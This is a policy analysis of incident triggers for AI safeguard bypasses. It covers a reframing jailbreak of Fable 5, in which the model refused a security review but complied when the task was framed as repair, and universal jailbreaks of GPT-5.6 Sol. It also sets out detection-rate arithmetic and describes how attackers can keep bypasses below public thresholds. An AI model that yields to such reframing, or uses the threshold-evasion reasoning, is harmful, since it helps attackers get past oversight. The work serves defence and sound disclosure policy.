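Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. By 30 June Anthropic had reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and it reported that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, had identified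 the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that in one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, and that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce that demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic had not mentioned the exploit code in its first statement, although working code is more serious than a list of known flaws.

Anthropic is an interested party. One of its commercial products was offline, and it had confidentially filed to go public. It also chose the models for the comparison and ran the tests itself.

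The only outside account of the Amazon report is *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* by Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who read the report at Anthropic's request. She writes that the researchers used open-source code with published flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but cooperated when they presented the job as ordinary repair work. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the patches.

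Her description supports Anthropic's account of what the model produced. Her argument that this was not a bypass is less convincing, because the model refused a task and then did much the same task when it was described differently. Anthropic itself calls it a bypass. Whether the bypass was dangerous matters more, and CyberScoop found other experts who thought the research had not shown that anyone could reach the capabilities that worried officials.

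CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing body, examined both the original and the new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree they are "extraordinarily strong". This assessment comes from Anthropic's announcement, not a CAISI report, and covers the safeguards as a whole, so it doesn't settle how serious Amazon's finding was. But if Anthropic has represented it fairly, it is hard to reconcile with an emergency order against the original version.

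### What each trigger would have done on 12 June

None of the three triggers would clearly have fired on the facts known that day, but each result depends on something that the public record leaves open:

| Trigger | Result on 12 June | Missing fact that could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Count: three bypasses with working attack code in seven days | Does not fire, with one known case | Whether other companies had found bypasses of their own |
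| Confirmed exploitation | Does not fire, because the known case was research | Whether a hostile group had used the technique |
| Severity score | Does not fire, because weaker models could do the same | Whether the technique also worked on harder targets |

Under the invented company's counting rule from the first section, Amazon's exploit demonstration is one case. However, CNAS writes that researchers at "several other companies" had also jailbroken Fable 5, and AI Central's *Investor and Informant*, a commentary newsletter, claims that at least five other companies contacted officials on 11 and 12 June. If all five had obtained attack code independently, the count would have been six, enough to meet the trigger. If they were passing on Amazon's finding or just expressing concern, it would have stayed at one. Anthropic believed that the government had received a single jailbreak.

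These companies reportedly went to the government, so Anthropic's own count might have missed their reports anyway. Fable 5 had also been public for only three days, too short a time to establish a normal weekly rate. New models attract people who want to test them, so a threshold taken from an older model could easily have produced a false alarm. Even if the trigger had fired on 12 June, it would have required a retrained classifier by 15 June rather than a shutdown that evening.

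CISA's standard for confirmed exploitation excludes security research, so Amazon's tests would not qualify. Financial Express relays a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the same technique, though it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic replied that it blocks access from inside China and that the White House had never raised the matter with it. One confirmed case would have been enough to activate the trigger, but CISA's practice is to wait for better evidence when the existing evidence is doubtful.

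CISA's 2026 directive would have allowed an even slower response. Fable 5 was publicly exposed, the attack required manual steps, and nobody had confirmed exploitation. If minor help counts as partial control, the directive would have set a deadline of 60 days, or 14 days if officials had confirmed the Chinese group's use.

Anthropic drafted its severity scale, CJS, after the suspension, but graders can still apply it to the jailbreak. The jailbreak scores CJS-0, based on Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could do what Fable 5 did in response to it. The score would have stayed at CJS-0 even after 15 June, when Kahn (2026) published the jailbreak's wording in *Fix this code* and anyone could copy it.

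This result is limited because Anthropic's comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, which were already published or deliberately planted. A weaker model's success on those does not show what the same technique could have extracted from Fable 5 on well-defended software with undiscovered flaws. According to Anthropic, the underlying model finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts. If the jailbreak had given access to even part of that ability, its capability gain would have been high. Anthropic says the jailbreak did not give such access, but its announcement describes no test on harder targets.

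That third missing fact matters most. A harmless result would not have become dangerous because six companies repeated it, and a hostile group that used the technique would have gained little that it couldn't get from GPT-5.5. The third fact is also the easiest of the three to establish. Testers could have run the technique on difficult, unpublished targets and compared Fable 5's results with those of weaker models and of Mythos 5. This would probably have taken days, and it would not have required intelligence about a foreign group or reports from other companies.

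### The new classifier and the later loosening

Anthropic's permanent fix was a classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining answers may contain some information but not enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, so it doesn't predict how the classifier will perform against a new one.

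Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the exploit in Anthropic's tests. The fix therefore adds little protection against what Amazon demonstrated. It would help more if the technique could have drawn more harmful output from Fable 5, but that is still unknown.

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it has not said how much more often. Without that number, nobody outside the company can judge whether the update was worth making. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defenders, and later complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders while adversaries carry on.

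Anthropic has since relaxed Fable 5's biology restrictions. It had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because refining the biology classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. On 7 August, Anthropic announced an update that reduced biology-related fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead, by about 85% in its tests. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe permitted harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Most questions about everyday health, education and clinical work now get through, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic had planned to narrow the biology block, and doing so did not reverse the June update, which concerned cybersecurity.

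Anthropic loosened the cybersecurity restrictions separately. Fable 5.1, released in September, permits vulnerability discovery, the kind of task that Fable 5 had refused to do for Amazon's researchers. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes another approach, in which users receive defensive results such as a patch or a security alert without direct access to the model. The company considers this less risky because a malicious user has less opportunity to steer the model.

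Such policy changes complicate any trigger based on a count of bypasses. Getting the model to look for vulnerabilities was a bypass in June but permitted use in September, so the count would fall even if the same people were making the same requests. To compare counts over time, a developer would have to reclassify the older cases under the new policy.

### The universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol

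While Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 Sol, and the UK's AI Security Institute was testing its safeguards. Over several rounds, the institute reported jailbreaks and OpenAI changed the system in response. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, discloses that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round. Some worked during long agentic tasks, including finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The institute often developed a jailbreak within hours, and the jailbreaks did not appear to reduce the model's performance on public tests of offensive hacking.

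The testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and they could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. A real attacker would lack this help and would probably need longer to find the same jailbreaks, though the system card does not estimate how much longer.

OpenAI says that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the jailbreaks the institute reported, which does not mean that all of them had stopped working. The institute expects further testing to find similar ones. It was in a comparable position with GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI updated the safeguards after a universal jailbreak and that the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

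OpenAI gives exact figures for a different universal jailbreak, the best one that its own automated search found. It measured how many tasks an attacker could complete on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark:

| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, no blocking | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, no blocking | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, with the safeguards at the time | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after further mitigations | 0% |

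The first two rows show that the model kept almost all of its ability when jailbroken. The last row, like Anthropic's 99% figure, covers only one known attack.

A severity trigger would have led to very different responses in the two cases. The institute's jailbreaks covered a wide range of tasks and preserved the model's ability to carry out attacks, so they would score high on breadth and probably on capability gain. They would score lower on discoverability, because trusted testers with special access had found them and kept them private. On the available evidence, they were much more serious than Amazon's finding. Yet Fable 5 was offline for more than two weeks, while GPT-5.6 Sol went on general release after OpenAI had worked on the reported jailbreaks.

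Timing accounts for part of the difference. OpenAI could work on the safeguards before the public had access, whereas Fable 5 was already in use when Amazon raised the alarm. OpenAI also faced government pressure, and had delayed its full public launch because of it. But given the institute's warning, another universal jailbreak of the same kind would probably set off a severity trigger soon after the launch.

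OpenAI's approach to cyber misuse would also have given Amazon's finding a low priority. The company concentrates on universal jailbreaks because it believes a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each exchange will make slow and expensive progress. This is a good reason not to withdraw a model over a narrow jailbreak, but it is weaker when a single answer, such as a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw in widely used software, can do serious damage.

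## Under-reporting and what it does to a threshold

Severity scores and weekly counts are both based on bypasses the developer knows about. The developer never learns of most bypasses, and a count of five may represent five actual bypasses or five hundred. The share it does learn of is the detection rate, p, which affects when a trigger fires as much as the threshold does.

### Why the trigger fires after k/p bypasses

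Suppose the developer learns of each bypass with probability p, independently of the others, and its trigger fires once it has seen k of them. Let E be the average number of bypasses until it sees one. The next bypass always adds one to the wait, and with probability 1 − p the developer misses it and has to start waiting again:

E = 1 + (1 − p) × E, so E = 1/p

If a company sees each bypass with probability p, it sees an average of one in every 1/p, so a trigger set at k observed bypasses fires after an average of k/p actual bypasses. With p = 0.05, a company that has promised to act after five observed bypasses will act after an average of 100 actual ones.

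| Detection rate | Bypasses before a threshold of 1 fires | Bypasses before a threshold of 5 fires |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 5 |
| 50% | 2 | 10 |
| 20% | 5 | 25 |
| 5% | 20 | 100 |
| 1% | 100 | 500 |

Lowering the threshold can compensate for under-reporting only until the threshold reaches one sighting. At a detection rate of 5%, a developer that wanted to act after five actual bypasses would need a threshold of a quarter of a sighting. The lowest possible threshold, one sighting, is reached after 20 bypasses on average. With so few sightings, chance also has a large effect on when the trigger fires. A threshold of five is reached after 100 bypasses on average, but the standard deviation is about 44, and in roughly one case in eight the trigger still hasn't fired after 150.

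The k/p figure applies only to a rule that counts every case, however old. A time window makes the delay much longer. Suppose attackers succeed 20 times a week and the developer sees one of those bypasses on average. If the trigger is five sightings in the same week, the Poisson formula for weekly counts gives an average wait of 273 weeks, or nearly 5,500 bypasses.

The detection rate also differs between attackers. Suppose half of all bypasses come from amateurs, whom the developer notices 9% of the time, and half from careful criminals, whom it notices 1% of the time. The overall rate is still 5%, and the threshold of five is still reached after about 100 bypasses. By then the criminals have succeeded about 50 times, and the developer has at best an even chance of having noticed any of those 50. Since nine out of ten bypasses it notices are by amateurs, it would probably design its update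 around their techniques.

### More reports or more attacks

The expected number of sightings is p multiplied by the number of bypasses. A developer that knows only the result cannot work out both factors. Suppose it saw ten bypasses in September and 20 in October:

| | Actual bypasses | Detection rate | Bypasses seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| October, if attacks doubled | 400 | 5% | 20 |
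| October, if detection improved | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| October, if attacks halved and detection improved a lot | 100 | 20% | 20 |

A trigger set at 15 a month would fire in all three versions of October, including the one in which the danger had halved.

Changes in detection effort can quickly change the number of reports. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company's reward programme for security flaws now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, because outside researchers use AI agents to find flaws and write them up. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised its rewards for software flaws in November 2026, more than quadrupling the midpoints of its ranges for medium, high and critical findings on average. An increase in reports to OpenAI next year would not necessarily mean that its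 software had become less secure.

Drug regulators have the same difficulty. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023) reports that adverse reaction reports in Ghana rose from 13 to 126 per million people between 2012 and 2018. Wider use of the Food and Drugs Authority's surveillance system, which collects these reports, is a more plausible explanation than medicines becoming almost ten times as harmful in six years.

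A developer can narrow down the cause of a rise in reports by counting each source separately. If bounty reports double after payouts increase, but staff monitoring forums with unchanged methods find as many bypasses as before, detection has probably improved. The developer could also measure its own monitoring by having testers carry out, say, 200 bypasses from ordinary-looking accounts without warning the analysts. If the analysts flag ten, the detection rate is about 5% for attacks of that kind, though criminals may hide better than testers do.

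### Why bypasses go unseen

Someone who gets working attack code from an AI model has good reason to keep quiet about it. The victim of a software intrusion often notices stolen data or a locked server and calls for help, but bypassing a model's safeguards may harm no one until the attacker uses the output. Even then, the victim may never learn that an AI model was involved.

The classifiers that the developer uses to block harmful requests are a poor way to find these cases, because the bypasses are the requests they failed to detect. Searching the logs with the same classifiers would miss them again. The developer needs a different method, such as having a slower, more capable model read whole conversations afterwards, or having analysts look for accounts with unusual patterns of use.

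Those methods need stored conversations. Some business customers have had zero data retention contracts, under which the developer keeps neither their prompts nor the answers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that effective detection requires comparing data across time and accounts, so the company introduced 30-day retention with Fable 5. The new rule covered organisations that used the model with zero retention, directly or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services. Consumer accounts did not change because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

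Many of these customers objected, especially in regulated industries. Anthropic dropped the data retention requirement less than three months after the launch, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. From autumn 2026, it is phasing in a replacement that combines automated monitoring with the option of keeping stored data in a cloud the customer controls. A month before Anthropic's change, OpenAI had announced a system that checks conversations without retaining them. Automated checks can preserve part of the detection rate. But when researchers discover a new jailbreak, analysts can search old conversations for it only if someone has kept the text and lets them read it.

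Thirty days is also a short time for that kind of search. Under the standard terms, Anthropic deletes prompts and answers after the retention period unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. If a jailbreak circulates for ten weeks before the company hears of it, most of the evidence may be gone. Customers with zero retention can also keep using older models on their existing terms, so bypasses of those models are especially hard to count.

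### Researchers without a channel

Researchers who find a jailbreak often want to report it but may have nowhere suitable to do so. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that, of the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from whatever programmes they had for reporting security flaws.

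Google relies on feedback buttons inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they could mark an answer as unsafe but could not describe the method that had produced it, and they received no acknowledgement. SpaceXAI asks people to report model problems by email. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

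The two programmes that pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons require researchers to apply, be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without the company's consent, even ones it has already fixed. OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that these terms leave it unclear whether a researcher whose jailbreak also works on a competitor's model may warn the competitor. That uncertainty would lower the detection rate at every company except the one the researcher reported to.

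Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks more openly. After the suspension of Fable 5, the company set up a programme that pays nothing but lets anyone submit a jailbreak without an NDA, tell other affected developers, and publish the finding once the timing is agreed.

Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic invites people to report jailbreaks by email and asks for enough detail to reproduce them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go too far when they write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere to send a weapons-related jailbreak safely. Email is still a weak channel, as Barton-Cooper's experience with SpaceXAI shows, and researchers have to know that it exists.

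Legal risk discourages reports too. Testing a model for harmful output usually breaks the developer's terms of use, and protections for security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. Longpre and Appel (2025) say in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers therefore report nothing, or tell one developer but not others whose models have the same flaw. Even when researchers do report, companies differ widely in whether they acknowledge flaws specific to AI, according to *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025).

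### FLARE-AI

In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that lets someone report a flaw once and send the report to many organisations. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) begins by comparing 12 existing reporting systems, only three of which allowed anonymous reports. The forms ranged from seven questions on one of OpenAI's to 53 at MITRE, a US research organisation. Most did not ask whether the reporter had already published the flaw, although recipients need to know this to judge how urgent the flaw is.

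A FLARE-AI report starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Reporters who answer yes to the last question get advice on contacting the right authorities instead of a normal submission form, because possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are required, but a reporter can fill in up to 30.

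The tool then produces a report in a standard format that other software can read. The reporter can download it without giving a name or storing anything on FLARE-AI's servers, or send it to any of dozens of developers, government agencies and incident databases. One recipient is CERT/CC, which has handled software flaws since 1988. Its experts review the report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

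FLARE-AI's design removes much of the duplicated effort and allows anonymity, which most other systems lack. Longpre and colleagues tested prototypes with security researchers, who filed reports on real flaws they had found earlier, and fixed the problems those researchers ran into. They leave the effect on reporting rates to future research. FLARE-AI cannot make a developer respond, and it doesn't capture bypasses by people who don't want to report them.

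### Measured under-reporting in medicine and crime

No one can observe every bypass of a commercial model, so p is unknown for AI. Medical researchers have measured the equivalent figure for harmful reactions to drugs. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviews 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers looked intensively for drug reactions in a particular setting, then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the results lay between 82% and 98%.

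That median corresponds to a detection rate of 6%, so a threshold of five would be reached after 83 cases on average. Across the middle half of the studies, that average would range from 28 to 250 cases.

Serious drug reactions often went unreported too. In general practice, five studies found a median of 95% unreported for all reactions and 80% for serious ones. In hospitals, the median for serious reactions was still 95% in five of eight studies. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away, had been reported to the national programme. Yet an Australian hospital had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions. A developer therefore cannot assume that serious bypasses will be reported unprompted, or borrow a single value of p from elsewhere.

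When doctors fail to report a drug reaction, it is mostly because nobody recognised it or nobody passed it on. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* notes that even a reaction recognised at the bedside may never reach the national system. The detection rate, p, is the product of the rates at these two steps, so if staff recognise 20% of bypasses and pass on a quarter of those, p is 5%. Attackers hide bypasses on purpose, which patients and doctors seldom do with drug reactions. But an AI developer can search its own logs, while a drug regulator cannot search every hospital's records.

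A case from cybercrime comes closer, because the police could see whom the attackers had targeted. In 2022 the FBI got inside the network of Hive, a group that locked organisations' files and demanded ransoms. The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said in January 2023 that only about 20% of the victims had reported to law enforcement. Although these victims certainly knew that something was wrong, at that rate it would have taken an average of 25 attacks to reach a threshold of five reports.

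### Estimating what a list of exploited flaws leaves out

NIST's proposed Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV) measure uses past EPSS scores, each a forecast for the next 30 days, to estimate how much the KEV catalog and similar lists miss. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, divide the time since a flaw's first EPSS score into 30-day windows and take the score from the first day of each. If a score is 0.1, the probability of no recorded exploitation in that window is 0.9. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the flaw has escaped exploitation in every window, and subtracting the result from one gives the LEV probability:

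LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − w₁ × EPSS₁) × (1 − w₂ × EPSS₂) × … × (1 − wₙ × EPSSₙ)

The weight w is 1 for a full 30-day window and proportionally smaller for an unfinished final one, so a 15-day window has a weight of 0.5. Two full windows with scores of 0.1 and 0.2 give an LEV probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.28. A real flaw in a WordPress plugin never had an EPSS score above 0.16, but its LEV probability was 0.70 after 20 windows.

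Adding up the probabilities of all flaws gives the expected number exploited. Of 66,125 flaws published between March 2023 and January 2025, Mell and Spring expected sensors to have seen attacks on 1,006, or 1.5%. The KEV catalog then covered about 0.5% of all listed flaws. The gap between the two percentages doesn't show how many entries are missing, because they refer to different sets of flaws and the catalog is limited to products relevant to the US government and critical infrastructure. A better sign of missing entries is that many of the several hundred flaws with LEV probabilities of almost 1 were absent from the lists Mell and Spring checked.

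Mell and Spring present the LEV probability as a lower bound because EPSS ignores past exploitation and therefore scores already exploited flaws too low. But they acknowledge that it would be too high if EPSS scores were generally too high, and small errors build up over many windows. A flaw with a score of 2% in each of 60 windows, about five years, has a LEV probability of 70%. If the correct score was 1%, the probability should be 45%. EPSS is also trained on attempted attacks, which may all have failed. Mell and Spring say that the margin of error is unknown and that they lack the data to measure it.

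LEV estimates how many flaws attackers have used but often cannot identify which ones. Even a list of all flaws with a probability above 0.1 would include less than 60% of the KEV catalog, because many exploited flaws had low scores.

An AI developer could use the same arithmetic for jailbreaks it knows about. If it estimated that each of 40 unfixed jailbreaks had a 10% chance of having helped a real attacker, it would expect four to have done so, even with no confirmed cases. However, it has no equivalent of EPSS to supply those probabilities, and the sum would leave out jailbreaks it doesn't know about.

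### Estimating unseen techniques from two sources

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake, can also estimate the total number of jailbreaks from two lists of them. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and then catch another sample. If few of the fish in the second sample have marks, the lake must hold many that the first catch missed.

Suppose a bounty programme finds 12 techniques, forum monitoring finds 15, and three appear on both lists. The developer knows of 12 + 15 − 3 = 24 different techniques. The bounty found three of the 15 from the forum, or 20%. If it found the same share of all techniques, there would be 12 ÷ 0.2 = 60. The Chapman estimator adjusts this calculation for small samples:

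N = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1 = 13 × 16 ÷ 4 − 1 = 51

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the overlap. The estimate implies that about 27 techniques are still unknown to the developer. It is rough, with a standard error of about 17. One more match would have lowered the estimated total to 41 and one fewer would have raised it to 68, so a dispute over whether two prompts use the same technique changes the estimate considerably.

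The method assumes that appearing on one list does not change a technique's chance of appearing on the other. Bounty hunters who read the forum break this assumption. If they copied two of the three shared techniques from it, then without copying the bounty list would have had ten techniques, one of them shared, and the estimate would have been 87. Easy techniques also break the assumption, because they tend to appear on both lists. In both cases the overlap is too large and the estimate too low.

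NDAs have the opposite effect, reducing the overlap between the lists and making the estimate too high. Without NDAs, three more of the bounty's techniques might have appeared on the forum. The forum list would then have 18 entries, six of them shared with the bounty, and the estimate would be 34. Overlap is also too low, and the estimate too high, when researchers and criminals form separate communities.

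Capture-recapture cannot account for techniques that a skilled group neither posts nor submits, because they can't appear on either list. For that reason, and because easy techniques are so common, the real number is probably higher than 51 unless NDAs keep many techniques off the forum. A third source, such as jailbreaks found in the developer's logs, would help the developer check how far any two sources depend on each other. The lists should also cover the same short period, before fixes and new discoveries change the set of techniques.

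Duplicate reports, which bounty programmes usually treat as wasted effort, provide the overlap this method needs. They are less informative if many AI agents run the same search and find the same things. The estimate also doesn't supply p for a count of bypasses. In the example, the developer knows 24 of about 51 techniques, or 47%, but it might see only 5% of the times people use them.

When a jailbreak of Fable 5 made headlines in June 2026, 0DIN said it already had 11 working ones. Its bounty business benefits from such claims. If Anthropic and 0DIN compared their lists, both would learn more from the overlap than from either total.

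### Reasons to keep quiet

An incident threshold can itself cause under-reporting. If the fifth confirmed bypass forces a company to restrict its model, the people who decide whether to confirm it have a reason to call it a duplicate, ask for more evidence or grade it as minor. Developers that grade jailbreaks of their own models can undercount in this way without hiding anything.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave give two further reasons a company might not acknowledge a universal jailbreak. Companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so the admission is embarrassing, and a written record of a known danger might help someone sue for negligence. As evidence that developers worry about liability, they cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for a bill limiting liability for mass harm from AI, a position OpenAI later retreated from. This testimony does not show that any developer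 has ignored a jailbreak report for legal reasons, and SpaceXAI's silence could equally be due to too few staff reading its inbox.

A customer that has built its product on a model may also hesitate to report a jailbreak, because it might lose the service. The suspension of Fable 5 after Amazon's complaint showed that this risk is real. Competitors have the opposite incentive, since they could win business if a report takes a rival's model offline. Heavy consequences can therefore lead to too few reports from customers and too many from competitors.

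These reactions can cancel out a stricter rule. With a threshold of five incidents and a detection rate of 5%, the trigger fires after 100 bypasses. Suppose a regulator lowers the threshold to two, expecting the trigger to fire after 40. If companies respond by looking less hard and grading more leniently, and the detection rate falls to 2%, the trigger again fires after 100.

A developer can weaken the incentive to suppress reports by making the first consequence small, such as an internal review. Having bypasses confirmed by people who would not have to pay for an update would also help, because they would have less reason to suppress a report. A shared severity standard would make lenient grading easier to challenge, and Kumari reports that the Frontier Model Forum has released the first version of one for cyber jailbreaks.

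### Bounties, legal protection and a clearinghouse

Bounties are meant to give researchers a reason to report valuable findings to the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's warning that without well-paid, legitimate channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. Google's flood of duplicates shows that outsiders will submit many reports to a programme that pays, but also that many of those reports repeat what the company already knows. For jailbreaks, the terms may put off some of the best researchers. Anthropic grades submissions to its weapons-related bounty programme with an internal rubric and decides awards at its sole discretion. After OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, users of the forum Hacker News complained about the NDA, and one wrote that the work suited them but that signing was a lot to ask. These comments are weak evidence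 of how many people stay away.

Permanent secrecy does not seem necessary. Thirty days after the fix, Google will automatically publish reports that were submitted from 1 December 2026 and earned at least $10,000. A jailbreak is riskier to publish than a patched software flaw because variations of it may still work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore propose that researchers describe their method only in general terms and keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential.

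Safe harbour, a developer's promise not to punish or sue researchers who act in good faith, removes a barrier that Longpre and Appel consider serious. Anonymous reporting offers some of the same protection. The evidence for both is mainly researchers' accounts of their own hesitation, and it includes no comparison of reporting before and after a company adopted either. Many organisations that test models professionally already intend to report. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for example, commits Transluce to warning developers of universal jailbreaks before publishing. Safe harbour probably matters more to individuals without lawyers.

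A third-party clearinghouse would deal with more of the problem. Under Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal, it would receive reports all year, grade them by a common rubric, inform every affected developer and the government at once, and publish how often jailbreaks occur and how long fixes take. It could also match reports from different companies, which capture-recapture requires. CERT/CC's long record with software shows that competing companies can work through such a body. CNAS would have US government agencies receive the reports instead. Agencies have more authority, but companies might report less if they expect another shutdown like that of Fable 5.

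All these remedies are meant for people who are willing to report. Developers would learn more about techniques from them, and a fix for a reported technique also stops criminals who use it undetected. But the remedies would do little to raise the detection rate for criminals' own bypasses, because that rate depends on monitoring and stored data.

A developer should also expect its counts to jump when a new reporting channel opens. If the detection rate rises from 5% to 20%, a threshold of five is reached after an average of 25 bypasses instead of 100. The developer could accept the earlier warning, or raise the threshold to 20 to keep the average at 100. With the higher threshold, the trigger would still be less likely to fire very late than before, because the standard deviation would fall from about 44 bypasses to 20.

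## How attackers adapt to thresholds and to fixes

Raising a threshold to match a better detection rate works only if attackers don't change their behavior. Attackers who know the rule can keep their visible activity below the threshold, so that the incident count no longer reflects the danger. They can also switch to another technique after a fix, so that the fix doesn't reduce the danger. Someone who wants to hurt the developer or its customers can deliberately trigger an update when there is no new danger.

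### Staying below a known limit

Cash deposits show how people respond to a fixed, public limit. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. The Treasury set that limit in 1972 and has not adjusted it for inflation, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress. Criminals have therefore had half a century to plan around it. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives the reports, calls splitting transactions to avoid them "structuring" and gives the example of depositing $9,900 on several days.

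AUSTRAC, the Australian counterpart, describes an offender who made 28 cash deposits of A$9,500, just under Australia's A$10,000 limit, into a credit card account, often two on the same day. Over five years the offender structured deposits worth more than A$2.5 million. A bank found the behaviour suspicious and reported it, so human judgement caught what the fixed limit had missed, but a solved case doesn't indicate how many others went unnoticed.

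*What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024), a study of US suspicious-activity reports, found a statistically significant rise in structuring after many cash businesses closed in spring 2020. It attributes the rise to criminals who had been mixing illegal cash with the takings of such businesses and had to fall back on small deposits when those businesses closed. The data depend on what bank staff notice and report, so the size of the real increase is uncertain. If that explanation is right, criminals preferred hiding their cash in ordinary business to structuring. For someone misusing an AI model, the equivalent would be a harmful request that looks like routine coding and raises no flag at all.

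A developer can look for structuring in its records. Suppose it announces that it reviews every account with five or more flagged requests in a day. Without the rule, the number of accounts might halve with each additional flagged request: 400 accounts with three, 200 with four, 100 with five and 50 with six. If the developer instead finds 300 accounts with four, 40 with five and 10 with six, then the users of about 100 accounts have probably stopped just short of the limit. Some of them may be innocent users who saw a warning and gave up.

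Keeping the count for a whole model below the threshold is harder for attackers. Strangers who share a jailbreak on a forum cannot do it, because none of them controls how often the others use the jailbreak. A disciplined group with a private jailbreak could, if it knew what share of bypasses the developer detects. Suppose the developer detects one bypass in 20 and acts when it detects six in a week. The group could then carry out 35 bypasses a week with less than a 1% chance of prompting action in any given week, provided that nobody else's bypasses add to the count. A developer that publishes its threshold should therefore be wary of also publishing its detection rate.

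### A small inspection game

Game theorists use inspection games to study an inspector who cannot check everything and a person who may break the rules. Here the inspector is the developer, which decides whether to review an account with fewer than five flagged requests. The account's owner decides whether to misuse the model. The payoffs, in arbitrary points, might be:

| | Developer reviews the account | Developer does not review it |
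|---|---|---|
| Owner misuses the model | Owner −40, developer −1 | Owner +10, developer −20 |
| Owner stays away | Owner 0, developer −1 | Owner 0, developer 0 |

A review costs the developer one point and stops the misuse before it does harm. Misuse that nobody reviews costs it 20.

Under the public rule, an owner who makes only four flagged requests knows there will be no review. The owner gains ten points from misusing the model and nothing from staying away, so the owner misuses it and the developer loses 20 points.

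Now suppose the developer also reviews accounts below the limit at random, each with probability r. The average payoff from misuse becomes

10 × (1 − r) − 40 × r = 10 − 50r

The attacker's average payoff from misuse is zero when the developer reviews one account in five (r = 0.2). If the developer reviews slightly more, misuse loses the attacker points on average, and a calculating attacker stays away. The reviews take about 0.2 points per account from the developer. Without them, the developer loses 20 points for each misused account, so random review is worthwhile if more than 1% of these accounts would otherwise be misused.

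Random review also works against attackers who split their work across accounts to stay under a fixed limit. If each account has a 20% chance of review, the developer has an 89% chance of reviewing at least one of an attacker's ten accounts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the accounts share a payment card or a writing style, one review may expose the rest.

An undisclosed limit offers some of the same protection, but only until attackers find it. They can open a few accounts, send a different number of suspicious requests from each, and see which accounts the developer bans. They learn much less from this if the developer picks a new limit at random every week.

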